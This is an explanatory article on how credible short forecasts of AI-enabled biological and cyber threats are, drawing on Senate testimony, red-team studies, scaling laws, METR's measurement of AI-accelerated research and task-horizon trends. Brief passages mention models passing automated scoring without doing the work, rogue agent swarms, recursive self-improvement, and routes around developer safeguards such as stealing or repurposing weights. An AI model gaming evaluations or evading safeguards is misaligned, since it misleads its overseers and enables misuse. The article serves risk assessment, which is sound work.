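# Near-term timelines for AI-enabled national-security risks: how credible are two-to-three-year forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

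## The claim and what would count as its coming true

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and more recently some governments' security agencies, have warned that AI could soon give attackers abilities that only a few trained specialists now have. The warnings mostly concern biology and computer intrusion, and they tend to give short timelines. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the first prominent one on 25 July 2023, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported that Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the steps in the harmful use of biology that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The systems available then could supply some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems expected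 in two to three years, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, AI would supply all of them.

Amodei sorted the risks of AI into three periods. Short-term risks, including biased answers, loss of privacy and machine-made propaganda, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks were two to three years off, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction. He gave no date for the long-term risks, which come from systems that act on their own and that people may fail to control. Amodei listed biology, cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology as fields open to misuse in the medium term, but the study covered only biology. For the other three, his testimony offers little more than a suspicion that something similar may be possible.

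A day after the hearing, Anthropic described the study in a little more detail in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The post reports that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing the company's model through a private interface, without the monitoring that applies to ordinary users. The model sometimes gave accurate and detailed answers at an expert's level, though this was rare in most areas. Larger models did better. Anthropic thought that a malicious user might already gain something over a person who had only the internet, though the effect was "likely small today". The field calls this gain uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. The post also warned that without mitigation the risks might be "actualized in the next two to three years, rather than five or more", a phrase that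 framed much of the later argument.

*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), given to the Senate that December, describes the firm's tests of Anthropic's models in more detail. The testers used several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon. They asked each one at least ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and the models answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. The testers also put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse. This comparison is the closest either account comes to measuring a trend, but it covers very few points in time. Casagrande inferred a shorter timeline from it than Amodei's, writing that a study done one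 year later might have found that models that "could truly aid misuse" were already available.

### Why the forecast is hard to score

The forecast would have been hard to mark right or wrong in July 2026, when its three years were up, first because "substantial risk" is not a probability. Going by the written text, Amodei could have meant one chance in five or four in five. If AI still cannot fill in all the pieces, that is the outcome the forecast made most likely under the first reading, but it counts heavily against the forecast under the second.

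Amodei seemed to raise the odds at the hearing. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he answers a question by saying that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which implies a higher probability than a substantial risk. Near the end he told the senators to "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". On that wording, the forecast runs to December 2026 rather than July.

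The forecast also depends on guardrails being missing, and Anthropic had already installed some before Amodei spoke. A chatbot's refusal to help in 2026 is therefore not evidence for or against the forecast. A test of the same model with its safeguards off would be, but for most leading models only the developer, or someone the developer gives access, can run one. Amodei's spoken statement left out the condition about guardrails and made a stronger claim than his written one. He wrote that AI could widen the range of people with the "technical capability" to conduct a large biological attack, but he spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

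The claim is about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities of an AI system that could materially help someone cause mass harm. The forecast would be true if an AI system acquired such an ability within two to three years, even if nobody used it. An attack during that period would not show that the forecast was true if the attackers were trained virologists who would have succeeded without AI.

Amodei understandably gave the Senate the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", so hardly anyone knows which steps were missing in 2023, or how reliably an AI system would have to supply a step for that step to count as filled in. He conceded part of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic was clear that AI might one day be capable of producing biological weapons, but that it was less clear what form the risks would take and how best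 to test for them.

For outsiders to be able to check the claim, it would have to be narrower than any of these quotations. A narrower claim could be that, by July 2026, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) without its safeguards will be able to guide a person with no specialist training through the steps that used to need a specialist. Someone would still have to decide how often this must succeed for the claim to count as true.

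Developers and governments have since tried to draw such lines in advance. These capability thresholds are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are due. The US government moved in this direction with Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. According to a former intelligence official in The Cipher Brief, the order directs two security agencies to work out, in classified tests, when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", and it asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release. The crossing of a threshold can at least be dated, but whoever sets the threshold decides what crossing it means, and a model can cross it without any attack having occurred.

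Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was talking about calendar time when he remarked on a "time horizon" that people would have thought unimaginable a few years earlier. AI researchers now use the phrase differently, so this section uses two separate terms. A forecast window is the period within which an event is forecast to happen, here two to three years. A task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a task time horizon of eight hours at 50% succeeds half the time on work that would take an expert a working day. The model may need only ten minutes to do that work, and the figure doesn't imply a date for any event. To derive a forecast window from a task time horizon, someone has to measure how fast the task time horizon grows, estimate how long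 the dangerous project would take a human expert, and assume that the growth continues.

### Four dates

Much of the disagreement over these forecasts is about which event the date refers to. There are at least four candidates, and people switch between them without noticing.

| Date | What happens | In cyber operations | In biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | A frontier model first has the dangerous capability | A model still inside its developer's offices finds and exploits unknown flaws in common software | A model with its filters off guides a novice past steps that used to need a specialist |
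| Access | People can get the capability without safeguards | Anyone can download a model that does the same | Anyone can download a model that answers what commercial chatbots refuse |
| Use | Someone uses it to attack | A criminal group breaks into a company with the model's help | Someone follows the model's guidance in a laboratory |
| Harm | Large harm follows | Hospitals or power supplies fail across a region | An outbreak kills many people |

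A model can have a dangerous capability well before it is widely available, because its developer can withhold it. This has already happened in cyber operations. Rosen and Covino recount in *After Mythos* that Anthropic judged the cyber abilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release. They add that an OpenAI model had reportedly shown similar abilities, which suggests that one company's restraint may delay wider access only briefly.

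In biology, Anthropic kept selling its models but added filters. Since mid-2025, these have detected and blocked output related to biological weapons, and in some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026). That expense suggests Anthropic does not consider the danger remote, but the filters are a precaution and do not establish that the capability already existed.

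In 2023 Amodei listed three ways to get past such safeguards: build an AI system from scratch, steal one from a developer's servers, or repurpose one that a developer has released. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. At the hearing Amodei explained that a company selling access to a model it runs can monitor use, change the model's behavior and cut off users, but can do none of this once the parameters are out. Anthropic added that people might adapt even smaller open models for biological misuse if the starting model was capable enough. The access date for a given level of ability is therefore often the day an open-weight model reaches that level, unless someone steals a capable model or finds a reliable way to defeat the filters sooner.

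Cyber operations and biology differ in how much work a person must do to put a model's abilities to use. In 2023 AI systems were mostly chatbots. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and Amodei told the senators that chatbots used as agents were "not particularly effective at that yet". An agent that works well can do much of a computer intrusion on its own, so a person may have little left to do. In biology, a person who gets advice from a model still has to buy materials and do the laboratory work, which leaves room for other defences, such as the screening of orders by companies that make DNA.

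Use is also hard to recognise from outside. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that "could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. This does not show that any of them intended to make a weapon, and the models had safeguards. It is weak evidence that the use date for biology may not be far behind the others.

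The gap before harm may be the longest, and Amodei himself expects one. In a passage from his *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), printed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he bets against biological attacks "the instant it becomes widely possible", but sees a serious risk of a major one as the chances add up across millions of people and a few years. Harm is therefore better forecast as a yearly probability than as a date. If, for illustration, each year after access carried a 3% chance of a major attack, the chance over five years would be about 14%. Five years without a major attack would then be the most likely outcome, and would be little evidence of whether the warning had been sound.

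The most quoted warning of 2026 gives a timeline without making clear what it applies to. On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) addressed a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), to business leaders. They anticipate that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and they write, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They give no probability and name no particular capability. They also write that adversaries were already using AI, so the months must refer to something beyond its use, but they don't specify what.

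Journalists and commentators filled the gap in different ways. CyberScoop reported that hacking abilities then confined to restricted models would reach the general public within the year, and the writer in The Cipher Brief also took "months" to mean the time until broad availability. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) took it to mean the time until attacks. Read literally, the original sentence is about when frontier models will be able to do certain things. All three readings could be right, but they would come true at different times, and different evidence would confirm them.

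### Who expects what

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in summer 2023, gave a similar timeline that autumn. It warned that future models without suitable mitigations could speed up the misuse of biology within 36 months, as The Stack's *OpenAI, peers warn in Red Team report that AI could support "misuse" of biology* reported. That period ends in autumn 2026, a few months after Anthropic's three years. By June 2026, almost three years after the testimony, Amodei considered the cyber risks to be here but wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". The six months he mentioned in September 2026 were for a different danger, swarms of rogue AI agents taking over the internet, and have no bearing on how soon a person could misuse a model.

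An obvious objection is that these companies can benefit from warning about dangerous capabilities, because strict rules can shut out smaller competitors and the warnings also advertise how powerful their models are. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. The 2023 findings are hard to defend against this charge because Anthropic chose the tests, ran them on its own model and kept the details private. It did brief US officials, all of whom, by Amodei's account, found the results disquieting. Gryphon Scientific was an outside organization, but Anthropic had invited it to take part.

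Security agencies do not sell models, but they too have a reason to lean towards short dates, since a false alarm does them little harm. The Five Eyes agencies ask companies to install security updates faster, retire old systems and limit who can reach critical ones, and they say that none of this is new. A company that did all of it would have wasted very little even if no wave of AI attacks came. So "months" is probably better read as a reason to hurry than as a calibrated estimate.

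Nobody at the 2023 hearing really argued for the view Anthropic opposed, that dangerous capabilities were five years or more away. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, came closest. He told the senators that it could be a few years but "could also be a couple of decades", because nobody can predict research. But he was talking about AI systems that escape human control, so his range applies only loosely to misuse.

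There is still a case for the longer window, partly because, as Anthropic's own account notes, doing harm usually requires combining many accurate pieces of information. Suppose a project has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. The system can therefore answer single questions impressively and still be useless for the whole project. At 99% per step, however, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time, so progress on the last few errors could look slow for years and then very sudden. Real projects are messier, since people can check an answer and try again.

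Others doubt that predicting when models will reach a given test score helps much in predicting attacks. Titus (2023), who studies AI in the life sciences at the University of Southern California, made this argument to the Senate in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, on the same day as Casagrande. Titus had asked several red teams how much of the information they got from models was already on the internet, and to Titus's knowledge nobody had checked. Titus argued that without this baseline one can judge neither the size of the risk nor its timeline, and that restrictions prompted by a false alarm could also harm people by delaying new drugs or better crops. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2024), a US advisory body to which Titus belonged, proposed judging risk by the type of AI tool, the user's skill with biological experiments and the user's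 intent, of which a model test covers only the first.

Casagrande was far more alarmed, but also acknowledged that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison of people with and without AI. In one small exercise where teams planned a biological attack on paper, those with a language model did better on the operational side but not significantly better on the science. Casagrande expected the next generation of models to help with the science too, while Titus wanted to see the larger comparison first.

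There is a similar doubt about cyber operations. According to The Cipher Brief, outside experts who examined the 2026 models saw no wholly novel threat, because AI finds existing software flaws faster. People who hold this view are not forecasting a later date, so rising test scores will not change their minds much. Trials that compare people with and without AI might, as might attacks that the attackers could not have carried out without AI.

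## From growth in computing to a date: the scaling argument

The two-to-three-year forecast in the 2023 testimony came from a calculation about computing. Amodei told the senators that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each factor but didn't multiply them together. Doing so shows how imprecise the forecast was.

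### Three rates multiplied

By Amodei's figures, the number of chips in a training run grew two- to fivefold a year. Chip speed doubled every one to two years, a factor of 1.4 to 2 a year. Algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, so a developer could get the same result with half the computing of the year before. Multiplying the three gives yearly growth of about 6-fold at the low end (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20-fold at the high end (5 × 2 × 2).

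| Time elapsed | Low rates | High rates |
|---|---|---|
| One year | about 6 times | 20 times |
| Two years | about 30 times | 400 times |
| Three years | about 180 times | 8,000 times |

AI researchers call this product effective compute, because it counts a better algorithm as if it were more hardware. Effective compute grows 8,000-fold in three years at the high rates, but takes more than five years to grow that much at the low rates. So if a dangerous capability needed 8,000 times the effective compute of the 2023 models, Amodei's own inputs would fit both his forecast window and the longer one that Anthropic argued against.

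In a statement to the Senate, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the computing used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s. Amodei's two hardware factors multiply to between 2.8 and 10, so that growth rate matches only the top of his range. Tenfold growth is also easier to sustain while budgets are small.

### What a scaling law predicts

The multiplication matters only if more computing reliably makes a better model. According to Kaplan, several of Anthropic's founders made this idea precise in 2019 by working out scaling laws, equations that relate a model's performance to its size and to the amount of data it learns from. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best-known versions in 2022:

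L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error at predicting text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and L is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many smaller training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With exponents that small, each further drop in error takes a much larger model and much more text.

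The computing for a training run is roughly 6 × N × D, so a hundredfold increase is enough for ten times the parameters and ten times the text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the fitted equation gives an error of about 1.94, so the model typically gives the right token a probability of 14%. With a hundred times the computing, the error falls to 1.81 and the probability rises to 16%. Developers can work out such figures before a run, which helps explain why they were willing to pay for ever larger ones. But the equation has no term for abilities such as diagnosing a failed experiment or finding a flaw in a web browser, so developers cannot infer from a rise from 14% to 16% whether the model has gained them.

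The weakest point of the argument is the missing step between better text prediction and a dangerous capability. Amodei called this step "straightforward extrapolation", but the history of AI tests suggests that it is far from straightforward. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at test scores in 2013, who might have predicted speech recognition scores for 2015 but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

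The best reply is that growth this fast makes a precise estimate of the requirement unnecessary. If a capability needs M times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is log M / log g. If an expert thinks M is 100 and it is really 1,000, the capability arrives nine months later than forecast at Amodei's high growth rate, and sixteen months later at his low rate. An expert who knew only that M was between 10 and 10,000 would get dates from nine months to a little over five years away. That range is a poor forecast, but it is enough to justify a warning.

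Abilities also tend to rise together, which supports the scaling argument. A model that predicts text better is usually better at chemistry and programming too, so researchers can combine its scores into a single index. Larger models also did better in Anthropic's 2023 biology tests, which fits this pattern.

The reply doesn't work if M has no finite value. Some laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If a model needs that knowledge and the training text doesn't contain it, more of the same training won't help, and the formula gives a date for something that will not happen. This is probably a bigger problem for forecasts about biology than for those about cyber operations, where a program can check whether an attack worked and developers can train a model on the results.

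### How the inputs have grown since

The growth rates have held up well. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that the computing needed to reach a given error in text prediction was halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together, these trends would increase effective compute 11- to 14-fold a year, well within Amodei's range. Over three years, it would grow roughly 1,400- to 2,800-fold.

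But developers have changed how they turn computing into ability. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors wrote in October 2025 that recent gains had come largely without larger training runs. Developers now train all the major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training rewards successful attempts. The gains are greatest where a computer can easily check the answer. Developers have also let models use more test-time compute, which is the computing done while a model works on a task. The equation above covers neither change, so slower growth in model size or training text would no longer imply slower growth in what models can do.

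Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability. For each measure, it fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a curve that bends upward, and checked which best predicted results left out of the fitting. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which are models trained in this newer way.

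A new training method might speed up progress only temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing. A developer can increase the computing spent on reinforcement learning tenfold without buying many chips while that share is small, but once it is large, this spending can grow only as fast as the whole computing budget.

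The whole budget also has limits, and the supply of chips is the easiest to quantify. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3 times a year. That figure covers all uses, from training to answering customers. A single training run can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share of it, but if its hardware grew tenfold a year, the top of Amodei's range, that share would have to triple every year.

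When Epoch AI studied the limits on scaling in 2024, electric power looked like the tightest. Epoch still expected that developers could carry out a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. Data could also run short, and on a podcast in July 2023 Amodei put the chance that this would interrupt scaling at about 10%. Reinforcement learning has eased that problem somewhat, because a model's own attempts become training material. Rapid revenue growth can pay for a lot of chips while it lasts. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that AI company revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

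These limits have little effect on a forecast of two to three years. They matter more for forecasts of five years or more, because one year of tenfold growth increases computing more than three years of doubling would. If a dangerous capability doesn't arrive during the years of fast growth, it could easily take much longer than a simple extrapolation suggests.

### AI that speeds up AI research

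The 2023 calculation treats algorithmic progress as a steady doubling every year. It would underestimate progress if AI systems took over much of the research, since better systems would find better algorithms sooner, and those would produce better systems. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

The most detailed outside evidence on it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, training computing, headcount, code output and employee surveys, and they also interviewed about 15 people.

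METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence as well, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

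The estimate depends on how the analysis is done. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are treated, and that it drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. It also relies on models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's estimate is higher because it adds newer, unreleased models. According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and no other change in the rate. The difference matters for dates because a jump brings every later event forward by the same amount, while a faster rate brings events forward by more the later they are.

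#### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes fully autonomously, though there are some signs that this will change soon.

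In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's speedup can differ from the company's. It had learned to be cautious from its own trials with open-source programmers, which showed that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. METR (2026) reports that programmers took 19% longer over their tasks in early 2025 when they could use AI. In a later trial, returning participants took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both results are consistent with no effect. METR suspects that the true gain could be much higher, since the experiment tended to lose the people and tasks that benefited most.

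Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as many lines a day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa nevertheless argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

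Research also takes computing to test ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where computing is the amount used for experiments. In this model, making every employee four times as fast while holding computing fixed gives only 2.1 times the progress. To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to make staff about 3.5 times as productive. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's systems were giving a fourfold gain, meaning a gain as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in one.

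So either AI was helping far more by October, or something else had also grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the second explanation. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments. If labour and experimental computing both double, progress doubles too, but labour accounts for only 55% of the logarithmic gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share of the acceleration is below half. METR's finding about training computing doesn't settle the matter, because a company can expand its experiments without growing its main training runs any faster. If Tadepalli is right, the loop depends more on the supply of chips than one would infer from METR's 80%, and a government could slow it by restricting the computing that companies use for research.

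#### What Anthropic removed

This dispute is hard for outsiders to settle. Anthropic could cut any non-public information from the report, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose where they depended on the removed material, but it concedes that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

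METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free access to the companies' models. It also contradicted its host, Anthropic, whose August 2026 risk report described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga (2026) reported. METR judged that this public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, a company about to sell shares has little reason to object to a finding that its products are improving twice as fast as before.

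METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, and success on these can overstate a model's ability. In a separate study in March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that had passed automatic tests. In the other direction, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has at times understated practical effects. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the work and is not confident in its current view.

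### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

Three weeks before METR's report came out, Google DeepMind had published a much less alarming one. Its safety report for the Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole and rated the risk as low for now, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to work on about 88% of code changes. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

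The evidence behind this was thin. DeepMind surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists and tracked its own index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 1.3 times as fast, the same as the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, but the difference is not statistically significant. With only about six months of data, a modest speed-up would be hard to tell from chance. The two reports therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest, and the companies may also really differ. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing.

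Google's leaders have sounded less cautious in public. In the week Argon came out, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was getting on track for recursive self-improvement because Gemini models were helping to build their successors. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement and AI for science, wrote on X that the model was built into its own evolution, iXBT reported. Jain thinks the loop speeds up when the team refining a model asks for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips. Neither gave a measurement. Google has an incentive to understate any speed-up in a safety report, because finding a large one could oblige it to add safeguards. Executives promoting a new product have an incentive to overstate it, so it would be unwise to take either the report or their claims at face value.

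### What a faster pace does to a date

If a dangerous capability is P years away at the old pace of progress, and developers now move s times as fast, the wait is P/s years. At twice the old pace, five years of progress takes two and a half years.

| Pace compared with before | Basis for the figure | Time for five years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest of METR's estimates for Anthropic | 4.5 years |
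| 1.3 times | Low end of METR's overall judgement; also DeepMind's index since April 2026 | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 3.6 years |
| 2 times | METR's central judgement | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | High end of METR's overall judgement | 1.7 years |

An event five years away at the old pace would arrive within three years only if progress became about 1.7 times as fast. METR's central judgement is above that threshold, but its low end is not. If the pace kept rising, the wait would be shorter still. At twice the old pace in the first year and four times in the second, five years of progress would take 21 months. iXBT reported in October that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI expected something similar, with recursive self-improvement starting in earnest within 3 to 12 months.

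The division also assumes that all the remaining work speeds up equally. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, many of which resemble programming, and the figure may carry over much better to finding software flaws than to guiding someone through laboratory work. Suppose that two of the five years consist of work that AI research can't speed up, such as gathering data from slow biological experiments. Doubling the pace of the rest then shortens the wait only to three and a half years.

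The speed-up came late in the period covered by the July 2023 forecast. If progress had been steady until October 2025 and its pace had then doubled, the three years to July 2026 would have contained three years and nine months of progress at the old pace. Nine extra months is a modest gain for a forecast that already allowed a year's leeway. A forecast made at the end of 2026 would benefit from the faster pace from the start.

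## How fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing

The scaling argument starts from what developers put into a model. Forecasters can also estimate a date by measuring what finished models can do and extending the trend. The measure they use most is the task time horizon. It grows regularly enough to be summarized by a doubling time, the number of months it takes to double. But published doubling times range from about three months to almost ten, and both the tasks and the human timings behind them are open to dispute.

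### How the measurement works

METR introduced the method in March 2025 and describes the current version in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timing. METR then runs each model six times on every task, using a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Staff also look for runs in which the model passed the automatic scoring without doing the work.

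Models mostly succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. To find where success gives way to failure, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% task time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on METR's own tasks. With that value, p is 80% when t is about one fifth of h, so a model with a 50% task time horizon of five hours has an 80% task time horizon of about one hour.

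Researchers measure the trend by plotting the logarithm of models' task time horizons against their release dates, keeping only the models that beat all earlier ones. A straight line on that plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. On data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a particular date. An S-curve that eventually levels off is harder to rule out, because its early part looks just like an exponential.

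### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applies the method to cyberattack skills. In its "narrow" cyber tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, for example by taking a program apart or breaking into a website. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It measures time horizons at an 80% success rate and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. This low limit keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

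In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. AISI then tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above either trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI couldn't tell partly because its test was running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks have an estimated length of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. Without failures, a logistic curve can't be used to pinpoint where success drops below 80%, so the data give a reasonable lower bound for the task time horizon and hardly any upper bound. AISI also has only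 a few human timings for these six tasks, so the task lengths that matter most for the newest models are also the least certain. The earlier estimate of 4.7 months is more solid. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, although that check doesn't test the effect of the choice of tasks.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, made a separate estimate for offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten professional security experts (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). According to the results quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 452*, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two newest models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were also above the trend, with 50%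 success on tasks that take experts just over three hours. The newest open-weight model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the closed ones, or about one doubling.

A forerunner of the Lyptus study shows how much the measured task time horizon can depend on the test set-up. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, found a doubling time of roughly five months and a 50% task time horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Lyptus measured a horizon ten times as long. Some of the difference may be real progress, but Peters acknowledged that the first tests were single-shot, and the later study used more expert timing. The two studies found similar doubling times despite their very different horizons, which is a reason to trust the growth rate more than any single horizon,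 but forecasting when AI will reach a given capability requires both.

### Software tasks

METR's own series covers mostly software work, with some cybersecurity tasks. The first version, in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025. In early 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, though only 5 of those 31 had human timings. On the enlarged set, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old one. Revising the test therefore shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth, so a difference of a few weeks between two series may not mean much.

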